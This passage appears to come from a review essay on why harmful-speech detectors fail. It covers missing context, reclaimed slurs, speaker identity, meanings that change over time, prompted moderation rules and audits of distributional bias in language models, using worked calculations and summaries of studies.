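Statisticians call this bound the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) credits the formula to a 1968 paper by Cover. The formula does not depend on the detector, so a larger or better-trained model cannot lower the bound.

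In an invented example, people send the same sentence 1,000 times, 700 times among friends and 300 times as abuse. The table compares four rules, two of which also use a signal about the relationship between sender and recipient.

| Rule | Friendly uses flagged | Abusive uses passed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Flag everything | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Follow a signal that is right 90% of the time | 70 | 30 | 100 |
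| Follow a signal that is right 70% of the time | 210 | 90 | 300 |

Context has to be fairly reliable before it changes the best decision. The best rule that uses only the text makes 300 errors, and adding the good signal cuts this to 100. The weaker signal carries some information but doesn't reduce the errors. Of the 420 messages it marks as abuse, 210 are friendly, so flagging them all adds as many errors as it removes.

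If a platform considers a missed case of abuse more than 7/3 times as bad as a wrongly removed joke, its best text-only rule is to flag all 1,000 messages. That changes who bears the errors, but the detector still can't separate abuse from jokes because it gives every copy of the sentence the same score. Its AUC on these messages is therefore 0.5.

Missing context can affect few labels across a whole forum but a large share of those on harmful comments. On the Wikipedia comments that Pavlopoulos and colleagues studied, a detector that never saw the parent comment could have matched about 95% of the labels people gave after reading it. But nine of the 16 comments that people called toxic in context had looked harmless alone. Distributional bias exists only across many outputs, so a single text may contain no evidence of it.

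The bound is also hard to measure. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposed estimating it directly, by averaging min(η, 1 − η) over a sample of items. In practice, researchers replace η with the share of annotators who chose a label, and Ushio and colleagues show that this can mislead. With few annotators, the estimate is too low on average. If η is 0.5 and three annotators each independently choose the label with that probability, the expected estimate is 0.25 rather than 0.5.

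The estimate can also be too high if the annotators saw less than the detector did. In one collection of photographs, people labelled shrunken copies of the images, and the "lower bound" calculated from their disagreement was higher than the error rate an existing model had already achieved. In moderation, the estimate can be too low as well. If annotators see only the text and all imagine the same kind of speaker, they will agree, and the estimated bound will be zero even if real speakers differ.

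### Clues to who is speaking

Reclaimed slurs are the standard example for this view, because the same sentence can be acceptable from a member of the targeted group and abusive from anyone else. For each of 300 posts containing slurs, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* asked members of the targeted group whether they would want a moderation model to report the post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not.

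Perspective gave each post one score, regardless of who annotators imagined had written it. For posts with the n-word, the average gap between that score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 when they imagined an outsider as the author and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. A score that better matched their judgments for a Black author would have matched their judgments for an outsider less well.

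Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much the author's identity affects whether a post is judged harmful. They collected 109 tweets in which people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles had used a slur without apparent hostility. They then made up to eight versions of each tweet, replacing the slur with a different LGBTQ+ slur each time. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets and 82.4% if the author did not.

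If half the authors came from each group and the wording gave no clue to whether a post was harmful, 49% of the posts would be harmful and the best text-only rule would be wrong 49% of the time. Knowing the author's group would cut that error rate to about 17%.

Part of that gap comes from the definition of harm given to annotators. Under this definition, a pejorative slur or negative stereotype was harmful only when an outsider wrote it, and an insider's post was harmful only if it caused a reasonable fear of injury or defended an oppressive system. The figures therefore show the size of the limit under a rule that depends on the speaker's identity, and would be smaller under a rule that treated all speakers alike.

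The wording also helps more than this calculation assumes. For 464 of the posts, more than half the collection, both annotators agreed that the text itself showed the author was an insider. One tweet says that "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" places the author in the group.

The models of the time used these clues poorly. On the 464 posts, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.05. The models' recall figures imply that only about 15 of these posts were harmful, so GPT-3.5 must have wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the harmless ones. The lower bound doesn't explain those errors, because the deciding information was in the text, and a more capable model might well use it.

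*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 19 teams built systems to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in social media posts. The best text-only systems reached a macro-F1 of 0.90 in Italian, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English. Claude Haiku 4.5, combined with a database of reclaimed terms, won the English task. None of the other winning systems relied on a large language model for its decisions.

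The Italian score is high partly because some single words predicted the label. In the test set, "trans" appeared in 456 posts, only five of which were reclaimed uses, while "forcio", "forci" and "forcia", altered spellings of a slur for gay people, appeared only in reclaimed uses. Ferrando and colleagues had also searched for posts containing words such as "pride" and "rainbow". A system could score well by learning which words go with which label, without inferring who was speaking.

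Inferences about the speaker's identity are harder to check. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict from a user's post and biography whether the user was affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community. It reached an F1 of 0.74 in Italian and 0.78 in Spanish, but the labels came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and nobody compared them with how the users identified themselves. Adding this model didn't improve the detection of reclaimed slurs. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that a platform that profiled its users this way would also risk stereotyping them and invading their privacy.

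### The audit of reclaimed slurs

The most direct comparison of language models and moderation systems on this problem is *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), which tested how nine systems handle reclaimed slurs. It used the 300 posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, with 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (here the slur for gay men) and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

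Chance and Chang asked four general-purpose models to classify the slur as reclaimed or derogatory. Each model has a counterpart built for moderation. Most of these counterparts can't output those labels, so Chance and Chang counted verdicts such as "unsafe" as "derogatory", along with Perspective scores above 0.7. They then repeated the test with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use added to the prompt, which they call steering.

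| General model and moderation system | Higher F1 before steering | Effect of steering on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation | GPT-4o, marginally | Both rose |
| Llama 3.1 8B and LlamaGuard 3 | LlamaGuard 3, by 0.01 | Llama fell; LlamaGuard had no steered version |
| Gemma 2 9B and ShieldGemma | ShieldGemma | Both rose |
| WildChat and WildGuard | WildChat | WildChat fell; WildGuard had no steered version |

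Neither language models nor classifiers had a consistent advantage, and Perspective ranked near the bottom. Over all posts, kappa between each system and the majority of annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Its makers designed it to judge requests to chatbots, a very different task, but platforms do reuse such systems in new settings. Annotators had labeled about 59% of all the test posts as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have had an accuracy of about 0.59. Only the steered versions of GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better.

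Steering ShieldGemma meant adding a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. This raised its F1 for finding reclaimed posts from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 that always answering "reclaimed" would score. It also lowered ShieldGemma's average violation score by 0.13 on reclaimed posts and by 0.06 on derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, so the new sentence mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient.

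The models' explanations changed more clearly than their verdicts. Before steering, the models mentioned features such as emojis, hashtags and playful affection. Afterwards, they repeated the definitions, whichever answer they gave. The models also had to sort the context of each slur into one of eight categories, such as quotation or sarcasm. With the added definitions, Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.41, but WildChat's fell from 0.28 to 0.05 because it used only three of the categories.

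### What the audit proves

The annotators and the models were given different tasks, so these results support a limit on what text can reveal less strongly than they appear to. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group and then say whether the slur was reclaimed. The prompts in the audit's appendix show that the general models received no such instruction in the basic test. If a model labeled a slur derogatory on the assumption that the author was an outsider, the label could have been right for that case and still counted as wrong.

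The steered prompt told models to assume that the author belonged to the community. It therefore changed both the definitions and the assumed speaker, and the audit can't show which change helped or hurt. ShieldGemma's extra sentence mentioned reclaimed language but not the author. A third prompt with the assumption about the author but no definitions would have separated the two effects.

Even the models that received this assumption agreed poorly with the annotators, so a missing speaker can't be the whole explanation. One cause may be the labels. Krippendorff's alpha for whether a slur was reclaimed was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The average judgement of *k* annotators with an alpha of α has a reliability of roughly

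*k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α),

which is the correlation to expect between two such panels. With nine annotators for the b-word and six for each of the others, it comes to 0.71 for the b-word, 0.39 for the f-word and about zero for the n-word.

The systems' agreement with the labels was also highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. Chance and Chang connect this to AI systems serving Black users worst. They may be right, but unreliable labels could produce the same order, since no detector can consistently match labels that a second panel wouldn't reproduce. The earlier study gives better evidence for their concern. Perspective gave every post with the n-word an identity-attack score of at least 0.40, a finding that doesn't depend on the labels.

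The sample is also small. With 100 posts per slur, chance alone can move a kappa near zero by about 0.2 in either direction. In addition, 141 of the 300 posts come from DynaHate, whose texts people wrote to fool a classifier, so many of these posts may have no real speaker whose identity could help determine whether they are harmful.

The general models in the audit are all older ones, GPT-4o from 2024 and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The audit is good evidence that a platform shouldn't let these particular systems remove reclaimed slurs unsupervised, but weak evidence for a limit that applies to every detector. The argument for that limit depends on the mathematics and on cases where the wording is identical.

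### Intent

Knowing who wrote a post isn't enough to tell what the person meant. Dorn and colleagues found that when annotators judged an insider's post harmful, the author had usually applied the slur to someone else. Annotators were less likely to judge an outsider's post harmful when it quoted a slur, recalled hearing it or objected to it. Many trans and non-binary communities also use mock rudeness to build solidarity, which a stranger could easily mistake for hostility.

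Some of this uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Two people in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* gave opposite labels to a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment", because one connected it with Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Another post paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname, and Perspective had no way to take that into account. A model with more knowledge of music could do better on both, but it would still have trouble with a message that a friend and an enemy would word the same way.

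Writers can also deliberately obscure their intent. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) describes abusers who use double meanings so that they can plausibly deny the hostile one. If a writer succeeds completely, readers can't tell which meaning was intended, and η moves towards 0.5. People who want to avoid moderation have a reason to raise the bound, so in such cases it isn't a fixed property of language.

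How much the author's intent matters depends on how harm is defined. If harm is defined by the author's purpose, a detector needs evidence of intent. Perspective defines it by readers' reactions, so the missing information is about the audience instead. A platform could avoid judging intent by banning certain words for everyone, but it would then also remove reclaimed uses of those words.

### Meanings that change after training

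A detector can also fail because a word's meaning has changed since the detector was trained. "Snowflake" still means a flake of snow, but it is now also a political insult. Franzese and colleagues compiled a lexicon of 19 words that have gained a derogatory sense and kept a harmless one. They started with more than 21,000 candidates from existing lists and compared their use in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with their use in online posts from 2001 to 2024.

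A platform can't simply ban the word, because its old sense survives. Suppose 5% of a word's uses were abusive when a company trained its detector, and 60% are abusive now. If the detector learned to allow the word, its error rate on that word has risen from 5% to 60%. Retraining it to flag the word would lower the error rate to 40%. Fixing the remaining errors would require information from the rest of the sentence or from outside it.

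A change in a term's meaning therefore limits detection in a different way from an unknown speaker. New training data or an online search could supply the new meaning. The difficulty is timing, because a new code works best before many people have written about it.

Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues in which hate speech detectors lost more than 10–15% of their macro-F1 on texts written long before or after their training data. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models for the same weakness, using Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. The researchers attribute the general pattern to models relying on older word associations.

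Most of GPT-4o's decline probably happened simply because hateful posts became rarer, which lowers the F1 for that class. FLAN-T5-small, another of the models, caught no hateful posts in any year, so it had apparently labelled everything harmless. The F1 of such a model on harmless posts depends only on how common they are, and its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to about 29%.

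GPT-4o's recall, calculated from its F1 on both classes, was about 0.81 in both years. Its false positive rate rose from about 0.31 to 0.36. Even if neither had changed, the rarity of hateful posts would have lowered its F1 from 0.76 to about 0.64. GPT-4o's training data extended to October 2023, after the last of the posts, so this experiment couldn't test GPT-4o on words that appeared after its training.

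In a second experiment from the same study, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences that had the same meaning and differed only in whether they used an established term or a recent coinage. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the pairs, compared with 2.9% for Perspective. Perspective also had the higher macro-F1, at 0.71 to GPT-4o's 0.66. This is better evidence that unfamiliar words can affect a capable model's judgments. These words also predated GPT-4o's cutoff, so words coined after it might cause more errors.

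People also invent codes that were never ordinary insults. Chinese reviewers, for example, write "newspaper eat" to mean "not tasty". *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) reports that even strong models often failed to detect coded language in such reviews. Groups that want to avoid moderation can use the same methods, although the study isn't about hate speech.

Sometimes a language model has learned what a coded phrase means but misses that meaning unless the prompt tells it to look for one. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, describes an experiment by Mendelsohn and colleagues (2023) with a glossary of 300 dog whistles, which are phrases with a hidden meaning for insiders. A language model explained them better when the prompt also defined what a dog whistle is, so some of its errors came from the original prompt.

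### Written rules and community judgement

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that putting a community's rules in a prompt, and editing them as they change, can't replace the people who now make and apply those rules. This position paper reports no experiments and makes both a technical and a political argument.

The technical argument is that a community can't fully control a model's verdicts through a prompt, because its rules are only one influence on them. Models follow instructions in an order of priority, with the developer's above the platform's, so a community's rules apply only where they don't conflict with higher-priority instructions. Users can also try to manipulate the model through the text it is judging.

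The political argument would apply even to a model that followed its prompt perfectly. Besides matching posts to rules, moderators discuss unusual cases, hear appeals and change the rules when the community's norms change. Neumann and colleagues expect volunteers to lose the experience that good rules depend on if a model takes over the daily decisions. Communities may also begin to write rules that suit the model instead of their members. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people, because a model can't take responsibility for a decision.

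The main case for prompted rules, which Neumann and colleagues acknowledge, is practical. Editing a sentence is much faster than retraining a classifier, and automation spares people long hours of reading abuse. Chance and Chang cite a 2025 study in which giving models a written policy improved their detection of antisemitism. Their own audit found that outsiders could correct only the systems whose policy was in the prompt, although the corrections didn't always help. A community has more control over a flawed rule it can read and edit than over a company's hidden training data.

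Defenders can also question the comparison with human moderators. Many decisions involve no discussion, since a volunteer with a long queue may spend only a few seconds on each post. Models could handle the obvious cases and leave people more time for the difficult ones. This would fit the conclusion that models should assist, and it is similar to Chance and Chang's recommendation to automate only the decisions that don't depend on the speaker's identity and send the rest to people. The danger is that a platform will cut the human part to save money, which nothing in the technology prevents.

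The lower bound also applies to human moderators. If they see only "You're so dead tomorrow", they can do no better than 300 errors in the same 1,000 cases, even if they discuss the message as a group. But a moderator can look up the earlier messages or ask the recipient, and an appeal lets the sender explain. Some senders will lie, so the explanation is imperfect evidence. In the example, it would have to be right more than 70% of the time to reduce the number of errors.

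## Bias that shows only across many outputs

Moderators can't detect distributional bias by looking for more information about a single message, because each message may be unobjectionable on its own. "The woman is a nurse" is unobjectionable, and true of millions of women. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, points out that such a sentence becomes a problem only if a system gives women that job disproportionately often.

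Suppose two systems write sentences about hospital staff. The first describes half of the women as nurses and half as doctors, and does the same for the men. The second describes 90% of the women as nurses and 90% of the men as doctors. Both will often write "The woman is a nurse". If a detector that reads one text at a time accepts this sentence, it misses the second system's bias. If it flags the sentence, it also flags half of what the fair system writes about women, and a filter that used it would remove all female nurses from the text.

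The sentence is weak evidence of which system wrote it, because the second system is only 1.8 times as likely as the first to write it about a woman. The bias is a difference between how a system describes women and how it describes men, and the sentence doesn't show how either system describes men. Finding the bias requires comparing many outputs about each group, or the probabilities behind them.

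### Comparing word probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. Researchers who can read these probabilities can measure bias without making the model write anything. Rae and colleagues gave Gopher and the five smaller models in its family prompts such as "The nurse was a". They compared the probability that a female word, such as "woman" or "mother", would come next with the probability of a male one:

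*B*(occupation) = log [*P*(female words | prompt) / *P*(male words | prompt)].

*B* is zero when the two are equally likely, positive when the model leans towards women and negative when it leans towards men. The overall score is the average absolute value of *B* over 76 occupations, so a lean towards women for nurses can't cancel a lean towards men for carpenters.

Gopher leaned towards female words for 26 of the occupations, including dietitian, receptionist and nurse, with an average *B* of 0.52. For the other 50, including carpenter and sheriff, the average was −0.74. If *B* uses natural logarithms, female words were typically about 1.7 times as likely as male words in the first group, and male words about 2.1 times as likely as female words in the second.

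These figures give an overall score of about 0.66, but that score combines the link between gender and occupation with any general lean towards one gender. A model that gave male words twice the probability of female words after every job title would score 0.69, even though the job made no difference. Gopher's average *B* with the signs kept was about −0.31, so part of its score reflects a general lean towards men. Subtracting that average before dropping the signs would isolate the link with occupation.

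Rae and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and this bias. With the prompt "The nurse was a", bias fell slightly as the models grew, but changing "was" to "is" removed the trend. Measured bias was also much lower when the researchers counted only the words "male" and "female". A study that used a single template and word list could have reported a trend that depended on those choices.

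Larger models understood language better but weren't consistently less biased. In another test, the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The technician told the customer he had completed the repair". Accuracy rose from 53% for the smallest model to 71% for Gopher, but Gopher still did considerably worse when the correct answer went against a gender stereotype than when it fitted one.

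Probabilities can also show that a model handles one group's language worse than another's. *Perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. At every size, the models had higher perplexity on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. Larger models improved on both at about the same rate, so the gap remained. This test, unlike the occupation test, measures how well a model handles text from a group, which could affect the quality of service the group's members get.

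### Swapping one identity term

Most outsiders can't see a commercial model's internal probabilities, but they can send it pairs of prompts that differ only in an identity term and compare the answers.

Rae and colleagues did this with templates such as "The {attribute} person could", filling in "Christian", "Jewish", "Muslim" and so on. They had the models write 100 continuations of each prompt and used a Google classifier to score how positive each one was, from 0 to 1. Their bias measure was

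(1/|*G*|) Σ *W*₁(*P_g*, *P*_all),

where *G* is the set of groups, *P_g* is the distribution of scores for one group and *P*_all the distribution for all groups together. *W*₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance by which the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other. A result of zero means that every group has the same distribution. Comparing whole distributions can reveal differences that averages hide, for example if one group gets mostly neutral text and another gets equal amounts of praise and abuse.

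This measure showed no clear trend with model size either. Continuations about atheists, sheriffs, Middle Eastern countries, and both Black and white people were among the less positive ones. Gopher's continuations about white people often contained "racist" and "racism", probably because writers seldom mention that somebody is white unless the subject is race. A low score can therefore reflect the topics associated with a word rather than contempt for the group.

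Decisions are easier to interpret than sentiment. An auditor can submit the same loan applications under two names and measure bias as the difference between the approval rates. The auditor can also vary the user's own name, since a chatbot may answer differently depending on who the user appears to be. OpenAI's 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6 lists an evaluation of this kind of "first-person fairness".

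Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so when an answer changes after a detail in the prompt is swapped, the swap may not be the cause. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes comparing the whole distribution of answers before and after a change. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), the researchers ran each model repeatedly on the same patients before testing for bias. They excluded one model, MedGemma-4B, because it gave consistent ratings for under 4% of the patients, and its randomness would have looked like bias in a swap test.

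### How many outputs a comparison needs

Suppose a system makes the hero of a story a man 60% of the time when the user has a male name and 50% of the time when the user has a female name. To find a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, an auditor needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

stories per group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. Here *n* = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the auditor needs about 390 stories per group, or 780 in all.

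Smaller differences need far more outputs, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Telling 53% from 50% takes about 4,350 outputs per group. Pairing the prompts reduces this number by removing the variation between applications. If a swap changes the decision in 10% of pairs, 6.5% in one direction and 3.5% in the other, about 870 pairs are enough to find the same three-point difference, which means 1,740 outputs instead of 8,700.

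Testing many traits requires even more pairs. An auditor who tests 20 harmless traits at the 5% level should expect one false alarm. Auditors usually correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20, which nearly doubles the number of pairs needed.

Collecting more outputs from one prompt only measures the bias on that prompt more precisely. Rae and colleagues tried 800 continuations per prompt instead of 100 and decided that adding more templates was a better use of the same effort.

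Evaluators with access to a model's probabilities can avoid much of this sampling. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which start with a blank text and fill in its words over several steps. Before filling in any words, the model assigns a probability to every word in every position. Adding up the probabilities of "she" and "her" gives the expected number of female pronouns after one run of the model, whereas writing 120 stories takes 11,520 runs. Even then, a share near 50% measured on 120 stories has a margin of error of about nine points. However, the procedure that picks the words can shift the balance, and the expected share of female pronouns can differ from the share of female protagonists if stories about one gender use more pronouns.

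### Audits of newer models

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The tests covered 40 occupations, with 12 to 40 items each. In the table, a score of 1 would mean that a model always leaned towards men or the male stereotype, and −1 that it always leaned towards women.

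| Test | What the model does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes a person in its own words | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Rates opinions about work | +0.19 |
| Hiring | Must choose one of two equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

The direction of the bias depended on the task. When the models chose between equally qualified candidates, they picked the woman about 68% of the time, but their free-form descriptions of people still fitted the stereotypes. In a similar test of social class, they chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed the stereotypes in the same models' writing.

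Guey and colleagues overstate the evidence when they conclude that eight of the ten tests detected gender bias. They averaged the size of each model's score without its sign, and random noise alone makes such an average positive. One of the eight, Discrim-Eval, averaged 0.00 with the signs kept, and its direction was no more consistent than chance. The five tests in the table are better evidence because their direction stayed the same in at least 95% of resamples.

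Two well-known tests found almost no bias in the models. One of them, BBQ, asks questions that the text gives too little information to answer, and the models nearly always correctly answered "unknown". This is progress on direct questions about stereotypes, but the same models' free-form descriptions show that it doesn't carry over to everything they write.

The tests also disagreed about which models were most biased. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), while random rankings average 0.12. With so few models, the study could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. Adding six weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, didn't resolve the disagreement. The weaker models scored as more biased on only two of the six tests used on both groups. As with Gopher, greater capability didn't reliably mean less bias.

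The largest audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), found the opposite relationship between size and bias. It collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 open-weight models, using sentences whose correct label stayed the same whichever politician, country or company was named. For example, a country whose "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification" should be labelled "not credible", whether it is Sweden or Algeria.

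The models' answers nevertheless shifted with the name, favouring Western countries over the Global South and left-wing politicians over right-wing ones. Larger models had an average bias of 0.105, compared with 0.076 for smaller ones.

That comparison needs care because of how the researchers calculated the score. For each sentence, they measured how favourable the model's answer was with each name, subtracted the average over all names and divided by the standard deviation:

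δ = (*s* − μ) / σ.

The study then averaged δ over about 1,000 sentences per task. Dividing by σ removes the size of the shifts, so the average mostly measures how consistently a model favours the same names. A model whose answers always shifted slightly in Sweden's favour would score higher than one whose answers shifted widely in both directions. The larger models' preferences may therefore have been more consistent rather than stronger. The study also reports that training models to follow instructions reduced bias, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because the same two figures, 0.432 and 0.346, are given for this and for the variation between languages.

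Two medical audits show how much results depend on the task. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) swapped patients' race and sex and found no measurable disparity in the open-weight models it tested. It warns that model families with clean results on this task have shown bias in others, such as recruitment. The other audit, on triage, changed details such as race, language, insurance and housing, which shouldn't affect how urgently a patient needs care. Despite its training on medical text, one model, MedGemma-27B, kept the same urgency rating in only about 59% of cases, and about 29% of its ratings shifted significantly.

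### Language models as auditors

People designed most of these audits, so each one looks for biases that somebody had already thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, handed much of that work to language models. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loans and university admissions. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes traits that might affect the decisions. It doesn't see the decisions themselves.
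2. For each trait, a language model writes two versions of each application, one with the trait and one without it. Another check discards traits whose versions also differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions. If the trait doesn't matter, as many decisions should flip in one direction as in the other, and a statistical test checks whether they do.
4. A language model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions and drops the trait if more than 30% of them cite it, because the aim is to find influences that the tested models leave out of their reasoning.

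The system found effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women and every race effect favoured the minority group, in line with the hiring choices that Guey and colleagues observed. The system also found influences that nobody had specified in advance. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't require it, and both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in formal language.

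These effects were visible only across many decisions. For example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because the applicant had too much debt for their income, and approved the other because good credit outweighed the same debt. Either explanation seems reasonable by itself. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

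A capable model therefore can't detect distributional bias in one output, but it can help find such bias across many. A small classifier could score the outputs, as the sentiment classifier did for Gopher, but it couldn't propose a trait or rewrite an application. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the same paired design could be used for open-ended text, with a toxicity classifier's scores in place of yes-or-no decisions. Auditors can measure bias by comparing a detector's average scores across groups, even if the detector can't judge bias in any one text.

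To check the system, the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 test cases. The system caught 34 of them, or 85%, and always identified the direction of the bias correctly. The six misses happened in the last step, when the system's language model wrongly concluded that the biased model had disclosed its reason. In a separate test of that step on 100 examples, GPT-5.2 did no better than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, and both agreed with people at a kappa of 0.79.

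The system tests only the traits that a language model proposes, so it can't find biases involving any others. Rewriting an application to change only one trait is also difficult, and the quality check removed 42% of the proposed traits. Some odd cases still got through, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia. If the model also makes "female" applications slightly warmer in tone, the audit will measure the combined effect of gender and tone.

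*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that if one family of models both writes the test CVs and ranks them, its preference for its own style can look like bias about the applicants. The paper recommends using different families for writing and ranking. Elbouanani and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to write their test sentences but did not test GPT-5.1 itself. They compared bias scores from these sentences with scores from real tweets, news and other text, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.98 in two Llama models. This is good evidence that the invented sentences didn't create the bias, although GPT-5.1 had also edited some of the real text to remove identifying details.

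A model that resists a bias isn't necessarily good at spotting it in other models. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model checked the reasoning of a first before giving a final answer. Kimi-K2.5 was among the hardest models to mislead, but it was poor at catching the errors of a biased Qwen model. The study covers cognitive biases, such as following the majority or deferring to authority, rather than bias against social groups. It still suggests that models used as auditors need to be tested on auditing.

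Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, fair or not. A preference for applicants with better English might be reasonable when hiring for a job that involves writing, but is harder to defend when deciding who gets a loan. Their system reports the size of each effect, and people decide whether it is unfair.

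## Whether detection improves when the missing context is supplied

Four language models classified the comment "Why did they elect a sick person?", posted under an online video, as harmless. When the prompt added that the comment was about a Serbian politician struggling through an interview, all four classified it as toxic. Two people who knew the video had also called it toxic.

Tests like this change only the information and keep the wording the same, so they can help distinguish the three views. On the third view, detectors miss such comments because they lack information, so any detector that can read the added information should improve. On the comprehension view, more capable models should gain more, because they are better at working out what an added fact means for the comment. On the training view, facts alone will often not be enough, because a detector also has to learn how much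 weight the annotators gave them.

### The situation of a post

The comment is one of 4,500 in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian that Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025) collected from 15 YouTube and TikTok videos for *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*. Each model judged every comment twice, first alone and then with a short description of the video. The arrows in the table show the change when the description was added.

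| Model | Toxic comments missed | False alarms | Recall | Recall from a lower threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 811 → 480 | 332 → 467 | 65% → 79% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 962 → 708 | 86 → 105 | 58% → 69% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 912 → 494 | 199 → 303 | 60% → 79% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,112 → 860 | 83 → 165 | 52% → 63% | 65% |

The study reports an average gain in recall of about 12 points, though the gain calculated from its counts is nearly 14. False alarms rose for every model. GPT-4.1 had the best trade-off, catching 254 more toxic comments and flagging only 19 more harmless ones. Claude 3 Opus caught 252 more toxic comments but flagged 82 more harmless ones.

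The last column estimates how much of the gain came from flagging more comments overall. It gives the recall each model would have reached without the description if it had lowered its threshold until it raised as many false alarms as it did with the description. The estimate assumes that each model's underlying scores for toxic and harmless comments follow bell curves of equal width. Three models had recall 6 to 9 points above their estimates, so the description probably helped them distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones. Claude 3 Opus fell slightly below its estimate, which suggests that the description only made it more likely to flag comments. Capability doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-4.1 exceeded its estimate by about as much as the much weaker GPT-3.5 did.

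About half of the comments in the sample were toxic, which makes the trade-off look better than it would on most forums. If 5% of 10,000 comments were toxic, the description would help GPT-4.1 catch about 55 more of them but cause about 82 more false alarms. Gemini would catch about 91 more and raise about 450 more false alarms. In one actual false alarm, GPT-3.5 and Gemini labelled a joke toxic when given information about the match. The joke was that a footballer deserved veteran status for a foul that stopped a counter-attack.

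The two researchers labelled the comments and wrote the descriptions themselves, so they could include the facts they had relied on as annotators. A platform would have to find those facts automatically, and even the researchers missed some. Their description of a TikToker throwing money in the street left out his hairstyle, and the models misjudged some of the comments about it.

### Background knowledge and culture

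A description of a video adds information from outside the comment. A language model can also write background from the comment alone, using what it learned in training. That background may help a small classifier interpret an allusion, but it can't distinguish a threat from a joke in the same words, because the language model would have the same input for both.

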